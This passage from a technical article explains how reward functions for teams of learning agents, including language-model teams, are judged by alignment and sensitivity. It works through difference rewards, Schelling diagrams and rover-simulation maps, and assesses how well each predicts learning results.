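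The wonderful life reward was also easy to calculate, since each agent needed only the attendance on its own night. The shared reward required central communication about all seven nights.

A second experiment in the same paper shows that a sensitive reward still fails if it is misaligned. Wolpert and colleagues made two followers copy each leader's choice of night, and chose payoffs so that leaders pursuing their own wonderful life rewards would minimise the team's score. With leaders and followers rewarded separately, performance started badly and got worse. At week 500 an algorithm moved agents from randomly assigned groups into groups of three, based on how closely their past attendance matched, and gave each trio a common reward. The team then quickly reached the optimum.

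Later tests compared fixed actions for the wonderful life reward, which subtracts the team's score recalculated with the agent's action replaced by a fixed one. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer ran 60 agents through six versions of a bar problem, in which each agent attended between one and six nights a week. Using an average action, where the agent partially attends every night in proportion to average behaviour, worked well in all six versions. Using staying at home as the fixed action was somewhat worse throughout. Using full attendance every night did badly when agents attended only a few nights, but caught up when they attended six. The shared reward performed poorly in every version. However, the average action requires attendance figures for the whole week.

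The pattern also holds outside bar problems. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, 20 agents each chose a bin for one item, and the team tried to use as few bins as possible without exceeding their capacity. After 200 steps, agents learning from the wonderful life reward used 3.52 bins on average, and those learning from the shared reward used 7.84. With the wonderful life reward, 64% of runs finished within one bin of the best result, compared with none with the shared reward.

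### Language models that share one score

Teams of language models face the same difficulty. A typical team has a planner that breaks a question into subtasks and workers that search for information. If training gives every agent 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, a worker that finds the crucial fact gets 0 when the planner misuses it, and a worker that contributes nothing gets 1 when the others succeed.

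*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a training method that bases part of each worker's reward on an estimate of its contribution. SHARP masks one worker's part of the record, checks whether the final answer is still correct, and subtracts that result from the original one. The worker's credit is 1 if its work turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. Each agent's reward combines this credit with the shared score and a bonus for valid use of tools.

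SHARP removes each worker only from the full team, so its credit is a difference reward, although the paper presents it as an approximation of the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages an agent's contribution over every possible subset of its teammates. If two workers find the same fact, masking either one changes nothing, so both get 0, as they would under D. The planner then gets no credit for them either, even if it asked for a second search as a sensible check.

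Using an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, while MATPO, a similar planner-and-worker method trained on the shared score, averaged 30.81. The score rose from 47.00 to 50.76 on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, but only from 37.10 to 37.29 on FRAMES. Crediting only the planner raised the MuSiQue score to 47.60, and crediting only the workers raised it to 48.00, so most of the improvement came from doing both. The tool bonus may explain some of the gap between SHARP and MATPO.

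Training with SHARP also cut the share of harmful worker calls from 5.48% to 4.40% and raised the share of useful ones from 11.03% to 12.96%. The remaining calls, about 83%, had a credit of zero. Many were probably redundant. Others may have supplied a fact that a later step repeated, so masking the original call would not remove the fact. The same problem arises when a leader is removed from the calculation but its follower stays.

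*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the aristocrat utility to agents that act one after another. An agent's credit is the team's expected score after its action minus the expected score just before it. Both expectations include how later agents would respond. To avoid running extra trials, COSAC fits a simple regression to a batch of completed runs, splitting the team's score into a separate term for each agent's action. It then samples alternative continuations from the agents' current policies and scores them with the fitted model. COSAC repeats this for every batch, so the expected score it subtracts stays up to date as the agents' behaviour changes.

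Deshmukh and colleagues first tested it on an artificial task in which each agent chose among four actions, comparing it with MA-GRPO, which gives every agent the same team score. The figures are normalised regret, a scaled measure of how far the team's reward fell short of the best possible, so lower is better.

| Number of agents | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-GRPO (shared reward) | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.125 |
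| COSAC | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.102 |

The shared reward gave the better result with two agents and the worse one with six or more, and the gap widened as the number of agents grew, in line with the rover calculation. Another method, C3, works out individual credit by replaying the later agents' turns in the real environment, which uses a reward evaluation each time. On the same budget, its regret with ten agents was 0.273, more than twice that of the shared reward.

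The results with language models support the same conclusion, but the evidence is more limited. Deshmukh and colleagues trained teams of four small models on ten science questions, rewarding them for agreeing on the correct answer. The average reward during training was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with MA-GRPO. When they rewarded individual correctness instead, the averages were closer, at 0.757 and 0.738, and MA-GRPO finished training slightly ahead.

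In a team of four coding agents, only the last wrote the program that the tests scored. COSAC raised the average reward during training from 0.867 to 0.948, but the difference was statistically borderline (p = 0.051). COSAC did better on four of the ten tasks, tied on two and did worse on four, and one task accounted for 81% of the overall gain. Without that task, COSAC still reduced the average shortfall from a perfect score by 24%.

 

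In 22 of the 30 paired runs, both methods reached the same final reward, so the benefit was mostly faster learning. The size of the signal also mattered. COSAC's credits were about a quarter as large as MA-GRPO's in this team of four, so Deshmukh and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by four.

COSAC's regression can also bring back the conflict between sensitivity and alignment. Deshmukh and colleagues built a two-agent game in which the reward is 1 if both agents pick odd numbers or both pick even ones, and −1 otherwise. A sum of separate terms for each agent cannot describe this reward. With one term per agent, COSAC's regret was 0.144, worse than the 0.104 for the shared reward. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced the regret to 0.084, but the number of such terms can grow very quickly with team size.

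The two rovers would have the same problem. If all four outcomes are equally common in a batch, the best fit with one term per rover gives A a value 2 points higher than B, wherever the other rover is. Rover 2 would then get more credit for following rover 1 to A than for going to B, as it does under P. Once most runs in a batch end with both rovers at A, a new fit will give B the higher value, so the error may not last. A pairwise term would prevent the error from the first batch.

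## Plotting an agent's reward against the team's result

To calculate alignment or sensitivity, a designer must work out rewards for situations that never occurred. Simpler plots exist, and some need only the data that a training run already produces. These plots can expose a bad reward, but they can also make a bad reward look good or a good one look flawed.

### Curves over training

The most familiar plot shows each agent's average reward over training. For the two rovers learning from the local reward P, that curve rises while the team's score falls. The designer can see this only if the chart also shows the team objective G. When the two curves diverge this way, the designer has good reason to suspect the reward.

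Curves that rise together and then level off are harder to read, because the team may have found the best result or settled on a poor one. A reference line at the best possible score would help, but it has to allow for limits that no policy can overcome. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, separates these limits for simulated agents that adjust shared resources and want them at different levels. Part of the shortfall arises because no shared level can satisfy everyone, part because the resources move only in whole steps, and part because reaching the best level from the starting one takes time. Only the remainder reflects the agents' policies. Farzulla also scores the policies after training has stopped, from new starting points, because the end of a training curve still includes random exploration and continuing updates.

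A curve of the team's total reward doesn't show which agents did the work. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents on the game Cleanup. Apples grow only if agents clear waste from the water supply, but the reward for an apple goes to the agent that eats it. The researchers argue that no single number can track a group whose interests partly conflict, so they plotted the group's total reward alongside the amount of waste cleared and the equality of the agents' rewards. In the successful groups, two agents consistently did a large amount of the cleaning, so an uneven division of work is not in itself a sign of failure.

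*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in teams of five copies of a language model playing five rounds of a Cleanup variant with hidden rules. Over time, fewer agents did most of the cleaning, which could mean that the agents were specialising or that some were living off the others' work. Guo and colleagues told the two apart by plotting the team's total cleaning in each round. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high rate and their rewards held up or rose, which fits specialisation. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna and two other models cleaned noticeably less in the fifth round than in the second and earned less, which fits free-riding. GLM-5.3-Flash fits neither explanation well, because its cleaning declined only slightly but its rewards fell.

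### A scatter plot of the four outcomes

A scatter plot shows each outcome as a point, with the team's result, G, on the horizontal axis and one agent's reward on the vertical axis, and leaves out time. One would naturally expect a good reward to make the points trend upward, and use the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1, to measure how well it does so.

Across the four possible outcomes for the two rovers, rover 1's local reward P correlates much more weakly with G than its difference reward D does. For P, the points (G, P) are (10, 10), (16, 10), (16, 6) and (6, 6). G averages 12 and P averages 8. Multiplying each point's distances from these averages gives −4, 8, −8 and 12, which add up to 8. The squared distances add up to 72 for G and 16 for P, so the correlation is 8 ÷ √(72 × 16), or about +0.24. For D, the points (G, D) are (10, 0), (16, 10), (16, 6) and (6, 0), and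 the same calculation gives 64 ÷ 72, or about +0.89.

Both correlations are misleading. Half of the changes rover 1 can make move P and G in opposite directions, yet a correlation of +0.24 makes P look slightly helpful. D is fully aligned, but its correlation of +0.89 makes it look slightly flawed.

The trouble is that the scatter mixes rover 1's effect on the score with rover 2's. Two points may differ because rover 1 moved, because rover 2 moved, or because both did, and only the first kind of difference affects what rover 1 learns to do. The remedy is to draw a line between two points only if they differ in rover 1's choice alone. That leaves two lines for each reward:

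- **Local reward P:** with rover 2 at B, the line rises from (6, 6) to (16, 10). With rover 2 at A, it falls from (10, 10) to (16, 6).
- **Difference reward D:** with rover 2 at B, the line rises from (6, 0) to (16, 10). With rover 2 at A, it rises from (10, 0) to (16, 6).

The falling line shows the fault in P, which decreases there as G increases. On both lines for D, D rises by one point for every point of G. The lines are separate because D subtracts 6 from G when rover 2 is at B and 10 when it is at A. This difference, which rover 1 cannot influence, is the only reason the correlation between D and G is below 1.

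The average alignment score is the share of lines that rise. A vertical line marks a change that affects the agent's reward but not the team's result, and a horizontal line marks the reverse.

In larger teams, a scatter plot without joined points shows alignment less clearly. Suppose the third rover from the sensitivity example is added to the team, working alone at a site worth either 30 or 4. If every rover chooses at random, the correlation between rover 1's D and G drops from 0.89 to 0.28, and the correlation between its P and G drops from 0.24 to 0.07. D is as well aligned with G as before, but most of the variation in G now comes from the third rover. Joining the points still shows the alignment, as four parallel rising lines for D.

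Data from people can mix effects in the same way. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, had groups of five people play a version of the cleaning game. The river and the orchard are far apart, so players generally gave up apples when they spent time cleaning, but their cleaning made more apples grow for the whole group. A scatter plot of apples eaten against waste cleaned, with players from many groups, would combine each player's loss from cleaning with the group's gain, so it could slope either way depending on how much the groups differed.

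Unlike the alignment score, the scatter does show how large the changes are. In an earlier example, a rover's reward had an alignment score of 0.9, even though the alternative with the highest reward lowered G by 100. Across that rover's eleven positions, the correlation between the reward and G is −0.73, and the harmful alternative is easy to see on a chart.

### Reward correlation depends on the sample

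Farzulla gives a formula for the correlation between the rewards of two agents, i and j:

αᵢⱼ = (E[RᵢRⱼ] − E[Rᵢ] E[Rⱼ]) ÷ √(Var[Rᵢ] Var[Rⱼ])

Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two rewards, and E and Var are the average and variance over a sample of states and actions. Replacing Rⱼ with G gives the correlation for the scatter plot. Farzulla warns that what the formula measures depends partly on the choice of sample, so a reward has no single correlation that holds everywhere.

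The table gives the correlation between rover 1's reward and G when each rover independently chooses site A with the probability shown.

| Probability of choosing A | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.66 | +0.24 | −0.56 | undefined |
| D | +0.96 | +0.89 | +0.95 | undefined |

The rewards are the same in every column. A designer who took the sample while the rovers mostly visited B would think P was a fairly good reward. As the rovers learn from P, they move towards the right of the table, where P's correlation turns negative. Once both always choose A, nothing varies and the formula divides zero by zero. Farzulla notes that constant objectives need a different measure, based on distance. A team's recent behaviour may therefore be the least useful sample when the team has settled into a bad habit.

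Experimenters can also fail to create the correlation they intend. Farzulla reports two such faults in earlier versions of one series of experiments. One program for generating agents' preferences never produced a negative correlation, even at settings meant to represent opposition. Another generated opposed targets, but many lay outside the range the environment allowed, so the simulation moved them to the same boundary and they became less opposed. Farzulla's remedy is to measure the resulting correlation. The repaired experiment varied the correlation between agents' targets but didn't directly test the formula for rewards.

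Low conflict between agents also does not guarantee a good team result. When both rovers choose at random, their local rewards have a correlation of exactly 0, because each reward depends only on its own rover's choice. This correlation does not reveal that both rovers will end up at the same site.

### Schelling's payoff curves

The economist Thomas Schelling devised a diagram that separates an agent's own choice from everyone else's. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with hockey players who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. Schelling considered situations in which everyone has the same two options and each person's payoff depends only on their own choice and on how many others choose each option.

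The horizontal axis of a Schelling diagram is the number of other people who choose one of two options, such as wearing a helmet. One curve shows an individual's payoff for choosing that option too, and a second shows the payoff for choosing the alternative. At any point along the axis, the higher curve marks the better choice for the individual. The slopes show how the others' choices affect the individual's payoff. Schelling added a dotted line for the total or average payoff, whose peak marks the best outcome for the group.

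For two rovers, the horizontal axis has only two positions. The table gives the heights of the curves for rover 1.

| | Other rover at B | Other rover at A |
|---|---|---|
| P if rover 1 chooses A | 10 | 10 |
| P if rover 1 chooses B | 6 | 6 |
| G if rover 1 chooses A | 16 | 10 |
| G if rover 1 chooses B | 6 | 16 |
| D if rover 1 chooses A | 10 | 0 |
| D if rover 1 chooses B | 0 | 6 |

The two curves for P are flat, with A always 4 points above B. The curves for G cross, because A is the better choice for the team only when the other rover is at B. P is misaligned wherever its curves are in the opposite order to those for G, which here means whenever the other rover is at A. The curves for D also cross, with the same gaps as those for G, 10 points in favour of A when the other rover is at B and 6 points in favour of B when it is at A. If the other rover chooses A with a probability of 5/8,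 the two sites give the same average reward as each other under both D and G.

Drawing G is essential in this example. Schelling's dotted line is an average of the individual payoffs, and under P it would rise from 6 with both rovers at B to 10 with both at A. From that line alone, a designer would conclude that sharing site A was best for everyone. Schelling cautions that adding up payoffs may produce "a total of little interest".

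The dotted line is useful when the agents' rewards add up to G, as in the bar problem when only one night counts and its visitors split the value equally. In that case, the dotted line peaks at six visitors and then falls almost to zero, while the curve for attending never drops below the curve for staying away. With the wonderful life reward, the two curves cross just past the peak, at the seventh visitor.

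### Cooperators and defectors that learn

In matrix games, the payoffs for a Schelling diagram are part of the rules. For learning agents, "cooperating" may be a long sequence of movements whose payoff nobody knows in advance. Hughes and colleagues defined the diagram for this case in 2018. When ℓ of the other agents cooperate, one curve gives the average payoff to a cooperator, R_c(ℓ + 1), and the other gives the average payoff to a defector, R_d(ℓ). The cooperator's term uses ℓ + 1 because it counts the agent itself.

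To estimate the curves, Hughes and colleagues altered the environment to force some agents to cooperate or defect. In Cleanup, they created defectors by removing some agents' ability to clear waste, and encouraged the others to cooperate with a small reward for the group's success. In a second game, Harvest, where apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, they created cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. The diagrams confirmed that both games are social dilemmas, in which everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, but individuals can still gain by defecting. The curves describe the particular policies that training produced under these restrictions, so agents that cooperated more skilfully might earn more.

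Guo and colleagues assigned roles by prompt, telling some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. They tested teams of five agents with every number of cooperators from zero to five. In their version of Harvest, defectors earned more than cooperators no matter how many of the others cooperated. In their version of Cleanup, the curves changed order, as they do for G in the rover example. A defector earned more than a cooperator when the other four agents were cooperators, but a lone cooperator earned more than a defector in a team with no cooperators, because no apples grow unless somebody cleans. The labels describe what the agents were told to care about, though, and the defectors' instructions did not forbid cleaning. Each point on the curves also required its own set of runs. Testing six team compositions with three random seeds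 and five rounds per seed took 90 rounds for each game.

The outcome can be poor even when the curves cross. Schelling considered a case in which both curves rise as more people cooperate. People tend to settle where the curves meet, because nobody there gains by switching, but everyone would be better off if more people cooperated.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) points out that the diagram also requires each agent to have two options and treats all the others as interchangeable. When agents differ in their rewards or abilities, a single pair of curves averages over their different incentives. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore draws separate curves for each player in its asymmetric versions of the prisoner's dilemma. A rover's best move usually depends on its position as well as on how many teammates are doing the same thing, which is the argument for maps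 organised by the agent's situation.

### Valid formatting without success

Rewards with two parts are common in the training of language models, and they can produce encouraging curves for a team that is failing. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, trained pairs of agents on puzzles and other tasks. In the puzzles, one agent writes a program to find a solution and the other checks the result and gives the final answer. Each agent's reward combines a team part with a part for its own work:

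agent reward = α × team reward + local reward

Zhao and colleagues set α to 1. In the main experiments, both the team and local parts of the reward contained detailed hints. In Plan-Path, for example, where the agents must find a route across a grid, the planning agent earned most of its local reward for choosing moves on a shortest path. The researchers also ran an ablation, a test that removes part of a method to see what it contributed. In this test, they reduced the team part to 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise, and the local part to 1 if the agent's output was in a valid format and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with an 8-billion-parameter model.

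| Task | Untrained pair | Trained on format and success | Trained on detailed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) | 16 | 93 | 96 |
| Sudoku | 72 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Plan-Path | 71 | 89 | 93 |

The ablation's own table appears to have swapped the untrained scores for Sokoban and Sudoku, so the figures here come from the main results.

The agents clearly learned more than valid formatting on these tasks, and most of the improvement remained without the hints. But the ablation doesn't show how much the formatting reward contributed. Zhao and colleagues describe this test as giving positive feedback only for solving the task, but their reward definition includes formatting throughout, and they did not test a reward based on success alone.

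On a harder task, the formatting part of the reward could dominate training. The training method compares four sampled outputs with their group's average, so if none of the four leads to success, only their formatting rewards can differ. If a pair solved 16% of its tasks throughout training while the share of valid outputs rose from 50% to 100%, each agent's average reward would rise from 0.66 to 1.16 with no improvement in the team's results.

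Plotting the formatting and success rates separately would expose this immediately, but a single curve of the combined reward would not, particularly if the designer rescales it. Zhao and colleagues plot standardised rewards for the two Plan-Path agents of a smaller model, and both curves rise. The team improved too, solving 96% of the tasks after joint training. When the researchers trained each agent alone, however, its progress was a poor guide to what the pair could do. The agents' individual scores rose from 5% to 11% and 14.5%, and together they solved only 16%.

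A scatter plot of agent reward against success would also help if it shows how many runs fall on each point. In the hypothetical case, once every output is valid, 84% of runs have a reward of 1 and fail, and 16% have a reward of 2 and succeed. The correlation is +1 even though the pair usually fails, because success is the only thing that still varies.

A designer can isolate the formatting reward by taking a failed run, replacing one agent's invalid output with a valid one, and leaving its partner's earlier outputs unchanged. If the run still fails, the line joining the two points is vertical, because the agent's reward has risen by 1 and the team's result has not changed. The designer should repeat the comparison several times, since the partner may respond differently in later turns. On a Schelling diagram for this team, the reward curve for valid output would lie above the curve for invalid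 output, while the two curves for success would coincide.

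## Maps of alignment and sensitivity, and how well they predicted learning

A Schelling diagram sorts an agent's situations by how many teammates have made a given choice. In 2005 Agogino and Tumer proposed sorting them by what the agent can sense around it, so that a designer can see in which situations a reward is misaligned or insensitive. They drew such maps for four rewards in a simulation of planetary rovers, then trained teams on the same rewards to test how well the maps predicted learning.

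### The rover simulation

Thirty rovers move around a flat area of 100 by 115 units that contains a number of points of interest. Each point has a value, and observing it earns that value divided by the square of the rover's distance from it. Moving closer than 5 units brings no further gain. At each time step, the team objective is

G(z) = Σⱼ Vⱼ ÷ minᵢ δ(Lⱼ, Lᵢ)

Vⱼ is the value of point j, and Lⱼ and Lᵢ are the locations of the point and of rover i. δ is the squared distance between them or 25, whichever is larger. (The printed definition takes the smaller, which looks like a misprint because Agogino and Tumer describe the 5 units as a minimum distance.) The formula takes the minimum over all rovers, so only the closest observation of each point counts.

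Suppose two rovers observe a point worth 10, one from 5 units away and the other from 10. Their observations are worth 0.4 and 0.1, and G is 0.4. Under the shared reward T, both rovers receive 0.4. Under the local reward P, each receives the value of its own observation. Under the difference reward D, the closer rover receives 0.3, because without it the team would still have the other's observation, worth 0.1. The farther rover receives 0, because G would be the same without it.

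The 2005 paper also gives a shorter formula for D, which credits the closest rover with its whole observation. Under this formula, the closer rover in this example would lose 0.4 by leaving, although the team would lose only 0.3, so the formula can discourage moves that help the team. The maps show D as fully aligned, which suggests that Agogino and Tumer used the subtraction.

An episode lasts 15 time steps and starts with all the rovers near the middle of the area. The team's result is the total of G over the episode. Each rover has eight sensors, two for each quadrant of its surroundings. One adds up the value of each point of interest in the quadrant divided by its squared distance, and the other adds up 1 divided by squared distance for each rover there. A reading rises with more objects or nearer ones, so the rover cannot distinguish the two cases. One teammate 10 units away gives the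 same reading as four teammates 20 units away.

A small neural network turns the eight readings into a movement, and the simulation adds 10% noise to that movement because real rovers do not carry out commands perfectly. Each rover trains its own network by simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to the network's weights and uses preset probabilities to decide which versions to keep. The rover uses one version for a whole episode and scores it by the rover's own reward.

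Agogino and Tumer used two layouts. In the fixed layout, fifteen points worth 3 each lie to the left of the rovers' starting place and one point worth 10 lies to the right. According to Yliniemi and colleagues, the best plan is to send one rover to the valuable point and spread the rest among the other fifteen points. In the changing layout, 100 equally valuable points are scattered at random in each episode within a 70-by-70-unit square around the start. Rovers can learn a particular route in the fixed layout, but in the changing one they need a general rule for responding to their sensors.

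### A difference reward with a limited view

A rover can calculate D only if it knows where all the others are. Agogino and Tumer therefore tested a fourth reward, D(PO), where PO stands for "partially observable". A rover calculates it the same way as D but counts only the teammates within 10 units, the farthest it can move in one step.

Agogino and Tumer write that D(PO) uses only about 3% of the information about other rovers' locations that D has. This figure is the share of the area that a rover can observe, not the share of its teammates. A circle with a radius of 10 covers 314 of the 11,500 square units, or 2.7%. All thirty rovers start close together, so at the beginning of an episode each can see most or all of the team. The 3% figure therefore makes the restriction sound more severe than it is, although each rover sees fewer teammates as they spread out.

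A limited view can be enough because distant teammates often don't matter. In the example with two rovers and two sites, suppose a rover can see its teammate only when they share a site. If they share a site, each adds nothing and can see the other, so D(PO) and D are both 0. If they are at different sites, both rewards equal the full value of the rover's own site. D(PO) and D are therefore identical in all four outcomes.

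In the larger simulation, D(PO) and D can differ. Yliniemi and colleagues describe two rovers on opposite sides of a point, both close enough to observe it but too far apart to detect each other. Under D(PO), each receives credit for the observation, although the second adds nothing to G. When a rover has no teammate in range, there is nothing to subtract and D(PO) equals P. D(PO) is therefore a compromise between P and D, and the radius within which rovers detect each other determines which it resembles more.

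### How to draw a map

The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the rovers take random actions, and record the states they encounter.
2. At each recorded state, sample alternatives and estimate the alignment and sensitivity of each candidate reward.
3. Reduce the rover's eight sensor readings to two coordinates. The horizontal one is the sum of the four readings for points of interest, and the vertical one is the sum of the four readings for rovers.
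4. Divide the plane into squares of equal size, and average the scores within each square.
5. Mark each square with a plus or a minus, and use brightness to show the strength of the result.

On an alignment map, a plus means the reward moves with G more often than by chance, and a minus means it is antialigned. On a sensitivity map, a plus means the rover influences its own reward more than its teammates do, and a minus means the reverse. On both maps, a brighter symbol marks a score farther from the dividing line between plus and minus. Squares that no rover visited are black.

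Squares on the right represent rovers close to many points of interest, and squares at the top represent rovers close to many other rovers. The bottom right corner therefore represents a rover with many points of interest and few other rovers nearby, and the top left represents the reverse.

Random actions do not depend on any reward, so a designer can record the resulting states once and use them to map every candidate reward. However, trained rovers may spend their time in different situations. Agogino and Tumer acknowledge that recording states during learning could give different maps, but they found little difference in a preliminary check.

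For the fixed layout, they also plotted alignment on a plan of the area. This plan shows exactly where a rover would go wrong, but it is of little use when the points of interest move every episode. Maps based on sensor readings still work in that case, and they also suit problems with no physical space, such as routing data through a network.

Adding up the sensors by type is the designer's choice, and another problem may have no obvious pair of sums. In the 2008 version of the study, Agogino and Tumer also derived the axes from the data using principal component analysis. This standard statistical method treats each recorded state as a point in eight dimensions, one for each sensor. It finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it in which the remaining spread is greatest. These two directions become the axes of the map.

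Each axis, whether chosen by hand or found automatically, is a weighted sum of the eight readings. The horizontal axis in step 3 gives a weight of 1 to every sensor for points of interest and 0 to every sensor for rovers, while principal component analysis computes the weights from the data. Its axes may mix the two types of sensor, and a cluster of minus signs is then harder to translate into a plain statement of when the reward fails.

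The 2008 study also includes a density plot, which shows how many of the recorded states fall in each part of the map. Suppose 80% of the states fall in a few squares where a reward's alignment is 0.4, and the rest are scattered over many squares where it is 0.9. Bright plus signs would cover most of the map, but the average over the recorded states would be only 0.5. Citing the 2008 study, Yliniemi and colleagues note that rovers are most often near the centre of the map, with moderate numbers of both teammates and points of interest around them, so a fault there matters more than one in a corner.

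### Reading the maps

In the fixed layout, P is best aligned in the bottom right corner, where a rover has many points of interest nearby and few competitors. Coordination hardly matters there, so rewarding a rover for its own observations gives it the right incentive. Alignment is weaker elsewhere, and one marked region is largely antialigned. P has high sensitivity everywhere because other rovers cannot affect it.

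T has the opposite pattern. It is fully aligned, but its sensitivity is low everywhere except on the right, close to points of interest. A rover learning from T gets a useful signal only after it happens to find something worth observing. D is aligned and sensitive throughout. D(PO) is slightly less aligned than D but more sensitive on the right, because distant teammates can no longer change it.

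Agogino and Tumer describe T and D as fully aligned in every square with data. Their printed formula counts ties as failures, so they presumably left ties out or treated them as agreements.

In the changing layout, the maps for D look almost the same, but those for T and P are much worse. T is so insensitive that Agogino and Tumer expected it to do only marginally better than random behaviour. P is consistently aligned only in the bottom left corner, where a rover is far from everything and its choices matter least. In more important situations it is often antialigned. D(PO) is less aligned than D but still consistently good.

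### The strip that P rovers would not cross

In the plan of the fixed layout, P is aligned close to the points of interest but antialigned in a strip between the fifteen points on the left and the valuable one on the right. A rover that crossed this strip could help the team, but its own reward would discourage it from crossing.

A simplified calculation shows how such a strip can arise. ItUses one point worth 45 in place of the fifteen points, with the valuable point 60 units to the right. One rover sets out across the gap while its teammates stay on the left and keep observing the point there. The table gives the rover's local reward and the part of G that comes from the valuable point, both at four distances. The rest of G does not change.

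| Distance from the left-hand points | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.118 |
| G from the valuable point | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.100 |

G rises with every step the rover takes to the right, but P falls until the rover is about 37 units across. Until then, the rover loses more credit for the points behind it than it gains from the one ahead. The team does not share this loss, because other rovers are observing those points from closer range.

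A rover that starts in the middle can therefore raise P by drifting left, unless its random movements take it far enough to the right. Agogino and Tumer read the plan the same way. They expected the results for P to depend heavily on the first random movements, because a rover would tend to stay on whichever side it reached first.

The plan for D(PO) has two aligned "bridges" across the same strip. Agogino and Tumer call the rest of the strip lightly aligned, while Yliniemi and colleagues call it neutral, with rovers neither losing nor gaining reward as they cross. Neither paper explains why the bridges are where they are. By the 2005 definition, D(PO) equals P when a rover has no teammate in range, so the improvement must come from comparisons in which a teammate is in range before or after the move.

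The definition in the 2014 article differs in that it also hides points of interest outside the rover's radius, so a rover in the gap would have no left-hand observations to lose. That would fit the description of the strip as neutral.

### Predictions and learning results

Agogino and Tumer trained teams on each reward and plotted G over 200 episodes. The table compares what they expected from the maps with what happened.

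| Layout | Reward | Expectation from the maps | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | T | Slow learning | Slow but continuing improvement, eventually ahead of P |
| Fixed | P | Reasonable performance | Fast learning, then a mediocre plateau |
| Fixed | D | Very good performance | Very good performance |
| Fixed | D(PO) | Better than D | Best of the four |
| Changing | T | Marginally better than random | Very poor performance |
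| Changing | P | Very poor performance | Worst of the four, and declining with training |
| Changing | D | Very good performance | Best of the four |
| Changing | D(PO) | Much better than T and P | Good performance, but behind D |

None of the expectations was clearly wrong. The most impressive was that D(PO) would beat D in the fixed layout. A designer who considered only alignment would have predicted the opposite, because D is fully aligned and D(PO) is not. But the maps showed that D(PO) was more sensitive near the points of interest, where the rovers' choices matter most. D(PO) did perform better, and it is also easier to calculate.

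The decline of P in the changing layout is a hidden coordination failure like that of the two rovers choosing between sites A and B. Agogino and Tumer conclude that a sensitive but badly aligned reward can be worse than acting at random. The alignment map, drawn from random actions, had indicated that rovers would learn the wrong things.

The maps were less help in choosing between D and D(PO) in the changing layout. D(PO) was again slightly less aligned than D. Agogino and Tumer predicted only that D(PO) would beat T and P. After seeing the results, they explained that its gain in sensitivity had been too small to make up for the lost alignment. The explanation is plausible, but the maps don't show how much sensitivity makes up for a given loss of alignment. A designer who sees a small loss in one and a small gain in the other still has to train a team with each reward to find out which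 is better.

### When rovers can see less

In 2014 Yliniemi and colleagues reported how a team's final score depends on the distance, from 1 to 100 units, at which rovers can observe each other. With a wide view, D gave the highest score, T the second highest and P the lowest. D still performed well as the radius shrank. The score under P stayed the same, because P takes no account of teammates.

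Rovers trained on T did worse as their view narrowed, but recovered slightly at very small radii. As a result, those with a moderate view of their teammates did worse than those with almost none. Yliniemi and colleagues suggest that rovers trained on T act more selfishly when they cannot sense others nearby, which brings their results closer to those of P.

This would follow if each rover calculates T from the teammates it can observe. A rover with no teammates in range would treat its own observations as the whole team's, so T would equal P. With a few teammates in range, T would still vary with their behaviour but would no longer match the real G, which could explain the dip. But D, as defined in 2005, would also become P at the smallest radii, and Yliniemi and colleagues report that D remained robust. The 2014 article's extra restriction on points of interest may explain this.

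The experiment does not test whether maps could have predicted the dip. The article maps T, P and D with a full view, and D with a radius of 10, but it does not map T with a limited view. If the explanation is right, maps of T at smaller and smaller radii should show its alignment falling and its sensitivity rising.

### How strong the evidence is

The comparison covers four rewards in one simulated problem. Agogino and Tumer say that other fixed layouts, from random scatters to checkerboards, gave qualitatively similar results, but they show only one layout, which they chose because it required moderate coordination. They devised both the maps and the simulation, and Tumer had earlier developed the difference reward with Wolpert.

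Tumer and Agogino also knew of some learning results when they made their predictions. *Evolving Multi Rover Systems in Dynamic and Noisy Environments* refers to results they had published in 2004 for an episodic version of the rover problem. In any case, theory alone would put D ahead of T and P in a large team whose members compete for the same points. Of the predictions in the table, those about D(PO) most needed a map.

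They judged both the maps and the match with the learning curves by eye. They did not reduce a map to a number to compare with a team's final score, or say in advance how large a difference in brightness would count as a prediction. Verbal descriptions of a map can vary widely. The 2005 paper describes the alignment of P in the fixed layout as better than random in most states, while the 2014 article, for what appears to be the same layout, describes it as low through most of the map. Both descriptions can be true of a score of 0.55, but only the first encourages a designer to try P.

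Tumer and Agogino's chapter helps check whether the ranking depends on the learning algorithm, because it replaces simulated annealing with an evolutionary method. Each rover kept ten networks, usually picked the best one, altered it at random, used it for 15 steps and discarded the worst network in the group. The world never reset, but points of interest occasionally disappeared and new ones appeared, so little of the original layout remained after 3,000 steps.

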